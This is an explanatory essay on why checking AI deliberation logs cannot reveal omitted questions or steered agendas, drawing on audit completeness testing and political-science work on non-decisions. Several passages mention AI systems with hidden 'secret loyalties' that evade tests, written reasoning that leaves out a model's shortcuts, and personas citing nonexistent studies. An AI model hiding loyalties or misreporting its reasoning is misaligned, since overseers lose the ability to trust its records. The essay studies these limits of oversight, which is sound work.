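# Omissions and agenda-setting that inspecting a deliberation record cannot reveal

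## Deliberation records and the choices made before they begin

A deliberation record is the stored account of the questions put to a group, the arguments its members made, the votes or judgements they took, and the conclusion they reached. The most familiar kind is a committee's minutes. When a hospital ethics committee meets for two hours about a patient's treatment, its secretary writes a page or two recording who attended, which items came up, what the members resolved and how they voted. The minutes omit most of the discussion and often contain nothing about the arguments the members rejected.

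Software can keep a much fuller record. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, introduced ADEPT, a system in which a language model plays six personas who debate a medical policy, each from an assigned moral outlook or professional role. ADEPT stores every prompt, reply and vote, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, so an outsider can trace who argued what and why. With six personas and three rounds, a patient reader can read the whole log. But Galliart (2026), in *How to Trace Multi-Agent AI Swarms with Jaeger v2*, a tutorial for programmers, wrote that reading the log "stops being a strategy" once five AI agents run together. An AI deliberation on a major moral question might use thousands of agents for months. If its log ran to a billion words, someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take about 33 years to finish it.

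Inspection means checking what a record contains by reading it, sampling it or testing whether each step follows from the ones before. Someone can inspect the minutes of a meeting quickly, but a billion-word log is so long that inspectors have to choose which parts to examine.

### The long reflection

The main proposal that would produce logs of this size is a version of the long reflection, the idea that humanity should settle its deepest moral questions before taking irreversible steps, such as spreading to other star systems. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes it as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life. He now treats it as one version of a wider idea, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

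Early statements about the long reflection proposed very long periods. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects several of them. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill imagined 10 billion people working on the problem for 10,000 years. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he suggested up to a million years. The reasoning is that people in most periods have confidently held moral views that later generations found abominable. Aristotle, for example, was clever and morally serious and still defended slavery. Nobody has good grounds for thinking that the present is the first period free of errors on that scale, and a civilisation that expanded through the galaxy now might carry its errors with it. Pausing for 10,000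 years to think would be a short delay compared with a future of billions of years.

MacAskill thought it very unlikely that events would go this way, and others who like the idea admit that nobody will freeze progress for centuries. AI appeals to them because it could make the reflection much faster. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 blog post, argues that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. If AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years, as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests it could, people will face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, including ones about races to grab resources beyond Earth. A reflection at human speed would still be in its early stages when those decisions had to be made.

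Supporters disagree about how much to leave to AI systems. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions themselves, because they could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Its conditions include strong evidence that the systems are not scheming and a period in which people still make the large decisions, mostly in consultation with AI. MacAskill was more cautious in 2018. He wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy and offer arguments while people kept the judgement about right and wrong, or passed it over gradually, and he called it reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. Under either plan, AI systems do most of the reasoning for a time while humans approve the result, and the humans' main protection during that time is the deliberation record.

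### Three ways to check a record nobody can read

A reader who commented on *For A Deep Reflection* raised an old worry that any step in a long chain of thought may be wrong, so a catastrophic mistake becomes more likely the more steps people take before checking their reasoning against the world. The usual ways of checking a long record address this worry fairly well because they look for faults inside the chain.

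Checkers can draw entries at random and examine each one closely. If one entry in a hundred contains a bad inference, a random sample of 300 will include at least one bad entry with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Sampling is much less effective at finding rare but important faults. If a million entries contain a single decisive error, a sample of 300 has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of including it.

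Approvers can save time by reading a summary of the log, now often written by another AI system. They then depend on the summariser's sense of what matters, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the dissent that would have changed a reader's mind. Publishing the entries next to the totals reduces this dependence. RadicalxChange's *Every statement and vote* does this for a human deliberation about AI and religious or cultural traditions. It lists the statements people voted on, with tallies for the whole group and the rate of agreement in each bloc, and marks figures based on fewer than five votes. It also identifies the three entries that the publishers left out as non-substantive, including "Not enough time, sorry".

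Checkers can also rerun the deliberation from the same starting point to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Language models vary from run to run, so a conclusion that recurs in ten out of ten runs is probably not due to chance. But every run uses the same instructions, so any bias they introduce will affect all ten.

All of these methods begin where the record begins, and an omission leaves no entry for anyone to sample, summarise or reproduce.

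### Five choices before the first entry

In an invented example, a council of governments asks an AI panel whether humanity should reserve 10, 30 or 50 per cent of space resources for later generations. Thousands of agents argue for months, producing a billion-word log, and the panel settles on 30 per cent. Auditors sample the log and find sound reasoning, the summaries are fair, and a rerun gives 30 per cent again. The council never asked the panel who should decide the matter, or whether animals or AI systems count.

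Before the panel produced its first argument, the council had chosen the questions, options, premises, wording and evidence.

The choice of question is the easiest to overlook, because a group busy with one question rarely notices the others. "How much should we reserve?" comes up only if somebody is entitled to do the reserving, and who that should be is still debated. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that countries and companies should need multilateral approval before they claim or use resources in space, because how these resources are allocated could shape the future for a very long time. The council might have asked the panel about that before asking about any percentage.

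The options determine which answers the panel can give. The list of 10, 30 and 50 per cent leaves out zero and every answer that is not a percentage. The same Forethought essay discusses delaying large-scale use of space altogether, and adopting rules that lapse after, say, 20 years unless somebody renews them. MacAskill once suggested an equal split among the 10 billion or so people alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, with trade afterwards. An agent on the panel could argue for any of these but would still have to vote for one of the three percentages. ADEPT, a real system, had the same limit. Its personas debated how to ration ventilators and voted on four policies fixed in advance. Zohny proposes, as a later improvement, letting personas amend the policies and draft new ones.

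A premise is a claim that the group takes as given before the recorded reasoning starts. In the invented case, the panel assumes that "later generations" means human beings and that whoever sets up a reserve can enforce it for centuries. The first assumption could greatly affect the answer. Bentham's Bulldog expects that digital minds, if they had political rights, might become numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. If such minds count, far more beings may have a stake in the reserve than the panel supposed, and 30 per cent may look too small. Someone who thinks they do not count can keep the figure. The log does not record this disagreement because every agent started with the same assumption.

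Wording matters even when the question stays the same. "Reserve for later generations" sounds prudent, while "withhold from everyone now alive" describes much the same policy less kindly. The phrase "resources of space" matters even more here, because it could mean the resources of the solar system, where the sun gives off about a billion times the energy that falls on Earth, or everything humanity could ever reach. Forethought holds that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Thirty per cent of the solar system's resources would be a negligible share of everything humanity could reach.

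The panel's evidence is whatever the council loads into it or lets it look up, which might include forecasts of economic growth and estimates of launch costs but nothing on animal minds. This choice can be made before the debate begins. In ADEPT, each persona's moral commitments, preferred questions and reading list sit in plain text files that people can edit beforehand. Zohny found that personas sometimes cited studies that do not exist. A careful checker can catch this by looking up the references, but can't catch the omission of a real study that way because there is no reference to look up.

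The five kinds of choice overlap. A loaded word can introduce an unstated premise, and a short list of options partly determines the question. Distinguishing them is still useful because different people often make them. A minister may pick the question, a civil servant the options and an engineer the reading list, and they may not have seen each other's choices.

Some records preserve part of this early work. RadicalxChange's table labels some statements "seed", which on platforms of this type normally means the organisers wrote them before participants arrived. One seed was that AI talks about a person's faith or culture "like an outsider describing it". Of the 35 people who voted on it, 14 agreed, 3 disagreed and 18 passed. Perhaps the statement did not fit what those 18 wanted to say, but the count alone is not enough to tell. Readers can see which statements came from the organisers,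 but not which ones the organisers drafted and dropped, or never thought to draft.

### Deliberate steering and accidental omission

An omission is a question, option, premise or piece of evidence that would have mattered but that the group never considered. The council may have struck the question "who should decide?" from its draft because members suspected the panel would recommend some other body, or it may have been short of time and never thought of the question. The panel receives the same instructions in both cases, so the two logs would differ no more than two runs of the same deliberation. An auditor who had both logs could not tell which council had acted in bad faith. Any surviving evidence of intent would be in earlier drafts, emails and the memories of staff.

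The steering could also come from an AI system rather than the council. Forethought's essay cites a warning from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who study how AI could assist a coup, that AI systems might have secret loyalties that tests fail to detect. If the council had asked such a system to draft the panel's questions, the system would have misled the council as well as the panel.

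Omissions are probably more often accidental than deliberate. MacAskill said in 2018 that he was most worried about the question of where society ought to be heading, because he expected that it "just never even really gets phrased". Most people around him assumed some simple form of relativism, on which knowing what people want is enough to know what they ought to do. He compared this to a few hundred years ago, when people asking "what do we want?" would have meant what white men wanted and seen no gap. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* raises the same worry about AI systems that reason morally from starting points people supply. Those people may fail to point to some important part of what humans value, although a large and varied body of writing would lower the risk. Zohny makes a practical version of the point about ADEPT, where certain injustices "may never surface" if,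 say, an indigenous health advocate is left out.

Accidental omissions are more common where everyone who drafts the agenda shares an assumption, and the people who would have objected often were not invited. So the lack of a motive is weak evidence that an omission is harmless.

Motive affects what checkers should do next and whether anyone should trust the council with the next agenda. A council that removed a question on purpose probably chose one that changes the result and will resist putting it back, whereas a council that forgot the question may accept the correction and run the panel again. Motive makes no difference to the 30 per cent, because the same questions went unasked either way.

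## Why checking every entry cannot show that a record is complete

Financial auditors dealt with missing entries long before anyone proposed AI panels. A company's ledger can mislead by including a sale that never happened or omitting a debt the company owes. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of American listed companies, treats these faults separately. "Existence or occurrence" means that the recorded assets, debts and transactions are real. "Completeness" means that everything that should be in the accounts is there. An auditor may have good evidence that the recorded items are real but none that the accounts are complete.

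### The direction of testing

To test whether an entry is real, an auditor starts with the entry and looks for the documents behind it. If the ledger shows a sale to a hotel, there should be an order, a delivery note and a payment, and if there are none the sale is probably fictitious. The auditor could do this for every entry and never find a debt the bookkeeper left out, because each check starts from something the bookkeeper recorded. To find missing entries, the auditor has to start with documents that exist independently of the ledger and check that each has an entry.

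The term for this in ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, is the direction of testing, and the example given is accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers. According to New Zealand's edition, the XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), testing the recorded debts may be relevant to whether the company has overstated them, but not to whether it has understated them. To check for understatement, the auditor can look at payments after the year end, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and delivery records that match no invoice. The IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, proposed a revision of ISA 500 in August, but its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for a final text, so the present wording still applies.

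Suppose a firm closes its books on 31 December showing debts of £2 million to 40 suppliers. The auditor checks all 40 and finds every debt genuine. On 20 January the firm pays £600,000 to a forty-first supplier for goods that arrived in November. The auditor can find the missing debt from January's bank statement, but could not have found it by checking the 40 recorded debts further.

Some auditors still test for completeness in the wrong direction, starting from the record itself. In December 2023 ACCA, a professional body for accountants, listed common failings from its reviews of audit firms. Some firms had tested whether a client had recorded all its sales by drawing a sample from the client's own ledger reports. Others had checked only that invoice numbers ran in sequence, which ACCA said effectively confirms that the accounting system "can count". It suggested, among other things, watching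 the client log into online banking, in case this reveals an account the auditor did not know about.

Engineers can number every entry in an AI log, as a business numbers its invoices, and seal the entries so that an inspector can verify that nobody has deleted one. But a question that nobody asked never had a number, so its absence leaves no gap in the sequence.

This argument assumes that the record is authentic, meaning that nobody has tampered with it, and faithful, meaning that it reports the reasoning that actually produced the conclusion. Unfaithful records are a separate problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's October 2026 safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run in which the share of a model's shortcuts that its written reasoning left out rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

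### Why a larger sample does not help

Reading a deliberation record, sampling it and testing its inferences all start from entries, as the existence test does. Suppose a share p of the entries is faulty. An entry that an inspector picks at random is sound with probability 1 − p, so n entries picked at random are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty entry is

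1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one faulty entry, an inspector has to sample about 3/p entries, where p is the fraction that are faulty. That is 300 entries if one in a hundred is faulty, and 30,000 if one in ten thousand is. An inspector with enough time or AI assistance can find even rare faults by reading more entries, or all of them if necessary.

An omission adds no faulty entry. In the invented case of the space panel, every entry on the merits of 10, 30 and 50 per cent may be sound, even though the council never asked who should decide. Then p is 0, and the formula gives 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 for every n, even when n covers the whole log. If an inspector recognises only a fraction d of the faulty entries they read, p in the formula becomes p × d. Raising d therefore helps to find faulty entries, but makes no difference when p is 0.

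The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor who tests a sample will reach a different conclusion than they would by testing every item, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, including the choice of a procedure that cannot meet its purpose, and it remains even if the auditor tests every item. The standard's example is that confirming the recorded sums customers owe cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. The amended wording of the paragraph containing this example takes effect on 15 December 2026.

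Stricter inspection would not pick out the steered records either. If the panel weighs only 10, 30 and 50 per cent and concludes that humanity should reserve 30, its last step is invalid without the extra premise that no other answer deserved consideration. An inspector could mark that step as a fault, so p would not be 0. But the inspector would have to mark every record this way, because no deliberation considers everything. A careful panel could also pass the test by concluding only that 30 per cent is the best of the three, and readers who quoted the figure would probably drop the qualification.

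*Questions as cognitive filters* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2025) follows a common approach in logic that represents a question as a way of sorting all possible situations into groups, so that the question has the same answer in every situation within a group. "Which of these three percentages is best?" sorts them into three groups. The situations in which 30 per cent is best all fall into one group, whether or not the council has the right to reserve anything. A complete and correct answer to the panel's question therefore does not show whether the council has that right.

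Conradie and colleagues build on an earlier theory that agents can normally learn only what fits the questions they already have. They extend it to group decisions, where the outcome depends on how the members' separate lists of relevant issues merge into one. The limit on learning is not absolute, because participants sometimes raise things that nobody asked them about.

### How much a clean inspection should reassure

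An inspector usually starts with some suspicion about the agenda, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far a clean result should reduce it. After a clean result, the odds that the council steered the deliberation equal the odds before the inspection multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a steered record would pass the checks divided by the chance that an unsteered one would.

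Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the council steered the panel. The checks look for bad inferences, false citations and miscounted votes, and a steered agenda need not produce any of these. If 95 per cent of steered records pass and 95 per cent of unsteered ones pass, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a pass should leave the inspector's estimate at 20 per cent. Ten more inspections of the same type should not change it either.

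The same clean result can be very good evidence about the reasoning. Suppose the inspector also thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the log was full of bad inferences, and that such a log would pass only 5 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent for a sound one. A bad log is then one-nineteenth as likely to pass as a sound one, so a clean result lowers the probability of a bad log from 20 per cent to a little over 1 per cent. The inspector can honestly report being nearly certain that the panel reasoned well, but a reader who takes the report as reassurance about the whole exercise goes beyond the evidence.

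A ratio of exactly 1 is a simplification. A narrow agenda gives a panel fewer things to get wrong, so steered records might pass slightly more often than unsteered ones. If 95 per cent of steered records passed and only 90 per cent of unsteered ones did, a pass would raise the suspicion of steering from 20 to about 21 per cent. Steering may also leave marks that a careful reader can find, which would have the opposite effect.

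### Marks that an omission can leave

The log might show a rejected proposal. For example, an agent suggests rules for space that lapse after 20 years, and the agent chairing the discussion rules this out of scope. The log might also show the subject narrowing without explanation, as when early entries discuss everything humanity could ever reach, later ones discuss only the solar system, and no argument in between accounts for the change. Or it might show an unanswered objection, as when an agent asks what right the council has to reserve anything and the next speaker returns to the percentages. Full logs are much better than minutes for finding such signs. If one of ADEPT's personas had complained about the four fixed policies, the log would include the complaint.

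Such marks are weaker evidence of steering the more often they appear in honest records, and groups often drop proposals for good reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of steered deliberations leave a mark of this kind and 10 per cent of unsteered ones do. An inspector who initially puts the chance of steering at 20 per cent should raise it to about 43 per cent after finding a mark. If a proper search finds none, the inspector should lower it only to about 16 per cent, which is a weak reason to stop asking questions.

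The marks are also hard to find in a long log, because a random sample will almost certainly miss them if they appear in only a handful of entries. A complete search by software is more promising, and the PCAOB lists effective automation among the situations in which an auditor might test every item. An AI system could list every objection in the log that received no reply, but inspectors would then depend on how that system identifies objections and replies.

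A more serious limit is that an issue can appear in the record only if a participant thinks of it. In 2018, MacAskill worried about questions that nobody ever phrases, and these leave no trace in the record. Copies of one AI model are likely to share blind spots, so a panel of thousands of them may raise fewer issues than a dozen people with different histories would.

Deliberate steering may also leave fewer traces in the log than carelessness does. A council that expects inspectors to look for rejected proposals can instruct the agents to stay on topic, or can choose personas unlikely to object. If enough councils did this, a log with no dissent about the agenda would be more typical of steering than of good faith, and the figures above would reverse. An inspectorate that penalised every visible rejection would encourage councils to do this.

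### What the inspector brings

Some gaps are obvious to the right reader. Someone who works on animal welfare might read the panel's log and see at once that nobody had mentioned animals. But they would be relying on a prior idea of what a discussion of later generations ought to cover, and an inspector without that idea could read the same log and find nothing wrong. Like the January bank statement the auditor used, that idea comes from outside the record.

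If evidence from one source is inconsistent with evidence from another, the XRB requires the auditor to work out what further procedures will resolve the matter. An inspector of a deliberation could follow the same rule by comparing the panel's list of issues with lists from elsewhere and asking the council about each difference. Statisticians can estimate how many items two independent lists both missed, but they need a second list to do it.

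ISA 500 also allows an auditor to treat an absence as evidence. For example, if managers refuse to give a written statement, the refusal is informative because the auditor requested the statement. An inspector could likewise ask the council to state in writing which other questions it considered and why it dropped them, and a refusal would be worth noting. A reassuring reply would be weaker evidence, since under the same standard asking people is ordinarily not enough to establish that an account contains no material misstatement. A council that had never thought to ask "who should decide?" could sincerely answer that it had dropped no questions.

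Omissions are harder to find in a deliberation record than in a company's accounts. If a debt goes unrecorded, the supplier still has the invoice and wants the money. ACCA's advice for a client that keeps no delivery notes is to work from movements of stock, because goods that leave a warehouse usually leave some trace. An unasked question may leave no such trace, although there is sometimes a near equivalent, such as a petition, a lawsuit, a published objection or another body's agenda on the same subject. If the people with a grievance never wrote it down, or if the beings concerned cannot write, an inspector has nothing to start from.

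The other difference is that accounting rules settle most disputes about what a complete set of accounts should contain, while no comparable rules list the questions that a moral deliberation should cover. People who think animals have no claim on the resources of space will regard the panel's log as complete, and people who think animals do have a claim will regard it as missing a central issue. Deciding who is right takes moral argument, which is the job the council gave the panel. In practice, an inspector can report only that a record is complete relative to some list, and has to say whose list it is.

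### Recording how the agenda was chosen

An obvious improvement is to record the earlier stage as well. The council could keep the minutes of the meeting at which it chose the panel's question, along with every draft. If it struck out "who should decide?", an inspector could see the deleted line in the council's record, even though the panel's log omits it. This works for any issue that somebody raised and dropped. The panel's log may run to a billion words, but these minutes and drafts might come to 50 pages, which one person can read in an afternoon.

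But the drafting meeting had an agenda too, and somebody decided who would attend and wrote their brief. If everyone present assumed that the council was entitled to reserve resources, the drafting minutes will omit the point, just as the panel's log does. The council could then publish a record of how it chose the drafters, but the inspector would want to know who chose the people who chose them. Each further record can show issues that people raised and dropped at that stage, but not issues that nobody raised. The series has to stop somewhere, perhaps at a treaty, a founder's decision or an engineer's first instruction to the system, and no record accounts for that first choice.

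Earlier records are still useful, because each stage gives people another chance to think of a missing question. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance at any one stage that nobody thinks of it. If the people at three stages think independently, the chance that all three stages miss it is one in eight. If the same assumption runs through all three, the chance stays close to one in two, however carefully each stage keeps its minutes. The gain from recording another stage therefore depends mostly on who took part in it. If a council picks drafters from its own staff and has them write the brief with the same AI model that will later run the panel, it will have a longer record to publish but will be little more likely to have thought of the question.

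## Issues that never reach the agenda

Around 1960, political scientists arguing about who ran American cities encountered the problem of unraised issues. Most of their evidence came from recorded decisions. Critics objected that the most powerful people in a city might be those who kept certain matters from ever coming up for decision.

### Counting wins in New Haven

Sociologists such as Floyd Hunter, who studied Atlanta, had identified a city's powerful people partly by asking well-informed residents to name them. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, thought a reputation for power proved little without evidence of decisions those people had won. For *Who Governs?* (1961) he traced decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He roughly measured a person's influence by how often they got a policy adopted over opposition,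 blocked someone else's, or launched one that nobody opposed. The most influential people differed from area to area, as Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. Researchers who found power spread out in this way called themselves pluralists.

Counting wins works only where there is a contest. Dahl wrote that a political issue hardly exists until it has the attention of a significant part of the "political stratum", his term for the minority of citizens heavily involved in politics. By that rule, tenants whose complaints no politician had noticed could not count as losers, because they had never been in a contest.

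In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider called organisation "the mobilization of bias", meaning that the rules, habits and values of any political body make some conflicts easy to raise and others hard. "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out," he wrote. A town council that holds its hearings on weekday mornings and invites only property owners will hear a lot about taxes and very little about rents, even though no one voted to ignore rents.

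*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) attacked Dahl and the other pluralists for seeing only one face of power, the kind that people exercise openly when they take part in decisions. It argued that people also exercise power when they sustain the values and procedures that keep awkward issues out of public view, and that the most successful manoeuvres of this kind never show up in a decision on any specific issue.

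Bachrach and Baratz took their test case from Dahl's book. New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, had a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents to back his redevelopment plans, and the commission neither initiated proposals nor vetoed his. Dahl concluded that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would dislike. The commission's minutes would contain no vetoes in either case.

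Evidence from outside the minutes helps a little. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) drew on his own observation of Mayor Lee and his aides, and on comparisons with other cities. By 1966 New Haven's renewal programme amounted to about $790 in federal grants per resident, compared with an average of about $54 for all cities. These figures make it unlikely that Lee was too frightened to propose anything. They are weaker evidence on whether there were other kinds of project that he never considered and the commission would have hated.

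### How a grievance fails to become an issue

The usual definition of a non-decision comes from *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963). A non-decision occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, power relations among groups or the instruments of force prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from deciding not to act. If a council votes seven to two against a smoke ordinance, it has made a decision, and the minutes record it. If the people affected by the smoke never bring the matter to the council, the minutes contain no record of it.

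Bachrach and Baratz's *Power and Poverty* (1970), which includes a study of Baltimore, describes the methods of keeping issues off the agenda in more detail. The crudest is force, as when local people beat or jailed civil rights workers in the American South. Threats and rewards are quieter. An employer may let it be known that complainers will lose their jobs, or the mayor may give their leader a seat on a board. Opponents can appeal to an existing norm and call a demand unpatriotic or socialist, so that nobody discusses its merits. They can also use procedure, sending the demand to a committee for prolonged study or inventing new rules that it has to satisfy.

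People can also stay silent because they expect to lose. Bachrach and Baratz imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, although nobody there has done anything to him. He may fear that his colleagues will think him disloyal, or expect that nobody will support him or that a committee will shelve his proposal.

Some of these methods are more likely to leave a record than others. Force may leave a police report or a hospital admission, and a referral to committee leaves an entry in the minutes, but an expectation of defeat usually leaves no record. Bachrach and Baratz found an example of the last in Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small American town they called "Springdale". The school administrators there had serious grievances, but rural values dominated the town, amateurs held most of the leading posts,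 and the town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote. The administrators kept quiet, so the votes gave no sign of discontent.

Wolfinger used the same book to point out that expected reactions can also help the weaker side. Springdale's Community Club pressed the village board to act, and the board usually gave way when enough people backed a measure, because its members feared a rival slate of candidates at the next election.

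AI agents deliberating for a council don't face jail, but they could still behave like the professor. An agent that has watched the chair rule two proposals out of scope may drop a third before making it. If the log includes the agent's private reasoning as well as its speeches, and that reasoning accurately reflects how the agent reached its decisions, an inspector might find the abandoned proposal there, whereas the minutes of a faculty meeting would not record it.

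### Clean air in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) used observation to study why many American cities with filthy air had never made it a political issue. Crenson chose a problem that is serious whether or not anyone complains, and that some cities had tackled and others had not. He therefore did not have to guess what a city might have discussed before asking why it had not.

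Crenson's main comparison was between Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago adopted an air pollution ordinance in 1949, and Gary in 1962. Crenson traced the 13-year gap mainly to who employed the residents. East Chicago had several steel companies, and no strong party organisation when it acted. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant employer, U.S. Steel, which had built the town. Greer's *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, an article about Gary's water pollution, described the town's steelworks as the largest integrated steel complex in the country, with a capacity of eight million tons a year.

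Crenson found very little that U.S. Steel had done to stop an air pollution ordinance in Gary. When campaigners approached them, the company's executives agreed that the air was terrible and then did nothing for or against a remedy. One campaigner wished the company had fought back, because a fight might have produced some progress. Crenson argued that the company's reputation was enough to deter action. People in Gary assumed that it could hurt the town if provoked, so for years hardly anyone pushed the matter. Even when the prospect of state or federal action helped force an ordinance through, its content reflected what people expected the company to accept.

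Two cities can differ in ways a researcher has not noticed, so Crenson also used interviews with local leaders in 51 cities, collected with help from the National Opinion Research Center. Differences in air quality and population make-up did not fully explain which cities treated pollution as an issue. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where leaders regarded industry as powerful, and the same tended to be true where party organisations were strong. Crenson's explanation for the party effect was that clean air benefits everyone a little, while party machines depend on giving jobs and contracts to particular supporters.

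The comparison supports a claim that nobody could have established from Gary's council minutes alone. Gary had a grievance, a similar town had acted on a similar one, and the obvious innocent explanations did not account for the difference. The evidence is still weaker than an experiment. The 51-city figures rest partly on leaders' beliefs about industry's power, and leaders in cities where pollution had never come up might have inferred from that silence that industry was strong.

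A rival explanation is that nobody suppressed the issue. A steelworker who wants both clean air and a job may reasonably put the job first. Baldwin makes this objection to the sociologist Steven Lukes, who used Gary as an example of power working against people's interests while assuming that cleaner air need not reduce employment. The central question is whether it would have. East Chicago's steelworkers seem to have faced the same trade-off and still got their ordinance, which counts against this explanation. But East Chicago had several employers, so no single company could threaten the whole town. That could have made the trade-off milder or made people less afraid to discuss it, and Crenson's comparison cannot fully separate the two.

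### When people do not feel a grievance

Bachrach and Baratz considered only grievances that somebody felt. They thought a researcher who found no conflict, open or hidden, had to presume that people agreed with the existing order. Lukes argued in *Power* (1974) that this approach missed the most effective kind of power. A group that can shape what other people want, through schools, the press or control of information, does not need to silence their complaints, because they will not have any. They may accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, or see it as natural or ordained by God.

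Lukes arranged the debate as three views of power, each wider than the one before.

| View | What a researcher studies | Conflict | Evidence of interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional (Dahl and the pluralists) | Decisions on key issues | Open | Policy preferences people reveal by taking part in politics |
| Two-dimensional (Bachrach and Baratz) | Decisions and non-decisions, including potential issues | Open or hidden | Policy preferences and grievances |
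| Three-dimensional (Lukes) | Control of the agenda, whether or not anyone decided to exercise it | Open, hidden or latent | Also "real" interests that people may not recognise |

Lukes used "latent conflict" to mean a clash between the interests of those who hold power and the real interests of those they exclude, even if the excluded people never notice it. He also dropped the assumption that someone must choose to keep an issue off the agenda. Institutions can maintain a bias through ordinary practice, and the people who benefit may not know there was ever an alternative.

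If people say they are content and a researcher says their real interests lie elsewhere, the researcher needs evidence besides his or her own opinions. Lukes held that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute, but fieldwork was needed to show what that evidence might look like.

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) examines the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company had acquired much of the valley's land in the late nineteenth century. The residents were poor and the land was rich in coal, yet for long periods few people challenged the owners. Gaventa looked for the reasons in the valley's history over roughly a century, studying how the company had gained its position, how earlier protests had ended, and when new ones began. He argued that people who lose repeatedly stop trying,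 and that their children may grow up without thinking the matter can be challenged. Some of them did protest when the balance of power shifted or outside support arrived.

One test of whether silence comes from contentment or pressure is therefore whether it lasts when the pressure lifts. But outside organisers bring ideas as well as support, so a sceptic can say that they created a new grievance rather than allowing people to voice an old one. Gaventa's century of history weakens this objection, because some of the protests came long before the organisers of the 1970s.

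Baldwin reports that Lukes, in the second edition of his book (2005), admitted that power need not harm the person subject to it, since parents and teachers have power too, and that he had been wrong to treat each person as having a single set of interests. Bachrach and Baratz, by contrast, suspected in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that their own idea of interests had been too narrow to deal with a community that showed no dissent.

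Developers deliberately shape what AI agents want by training them to have some dispositions and not others. If no agent on the space panel complains that the council left out the question of who should decide, the agenda may be sound, or training may have made the agents accept the task they receive.

### Which non-events deserve study?

Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, thought it was hopeless to study issues that never reach the agenda. For every event that happens, infinitely many do not, and he asked which of these a researcher should treat as significant. In any given year, for example, a city council might not build an opera house or ban car horns. If researchers choose which non-events matter, their politics may determine what they find.

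Polsby accepted one category as sensible, outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted but did not get. He thought Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of catching these as long as people pursued them explicitly. That condition excludes the school administrators of Springdale, who wanted something but had good reason not to pursue it.

Wolfinger argued that non-decisions could not be researched because the idea made unrealistic assumptions about politics and needed data that were hard or impossible to get, and because even the data researchers could collect would not show who held power. His most damaging point concerned the definition in *Power and Poverty*, which described a non-decision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's interests. By that definition, he observed, a decision-maker makes a non-decision every time he wins. The Baltimore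 study had also counted opposite facts as evidence of suppression, so no fact could be evidence against it. Its non-decisions included conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and even the main business association's support for racial integration, on the ground that this support deepened a split between middle-class and militant black residents.

In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argued that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control, where somebody keeps an issue off the agenda on purpose, with the general mobilisation of bias, which may work against the people in charge as well as for them. He saw nothing wrong with asking why a community had failed to do something. He considered intentional inaction a matter of power, which the ordinary study of decisions could deal with, but saw no reason to attribute unintentional inaction to anyone's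 power.

Bachrach and Baratz had answered part of this in advance. In 1963 they agreed that a non-decision is invisible, but said that researchers can observe both the latent issue and the bias that suppresses it. They added that the bias becomes easier to see when a suppressed issue breaks through, as the demands of black southerners had recently done, because the defenders of the old order then have to resist it openly and deliberately. In their 1975 reply, they accused Debnam of contradicting himself by saying both that studying decisions could reveal acts of this kind and that nobody could observe them because they were non-events.

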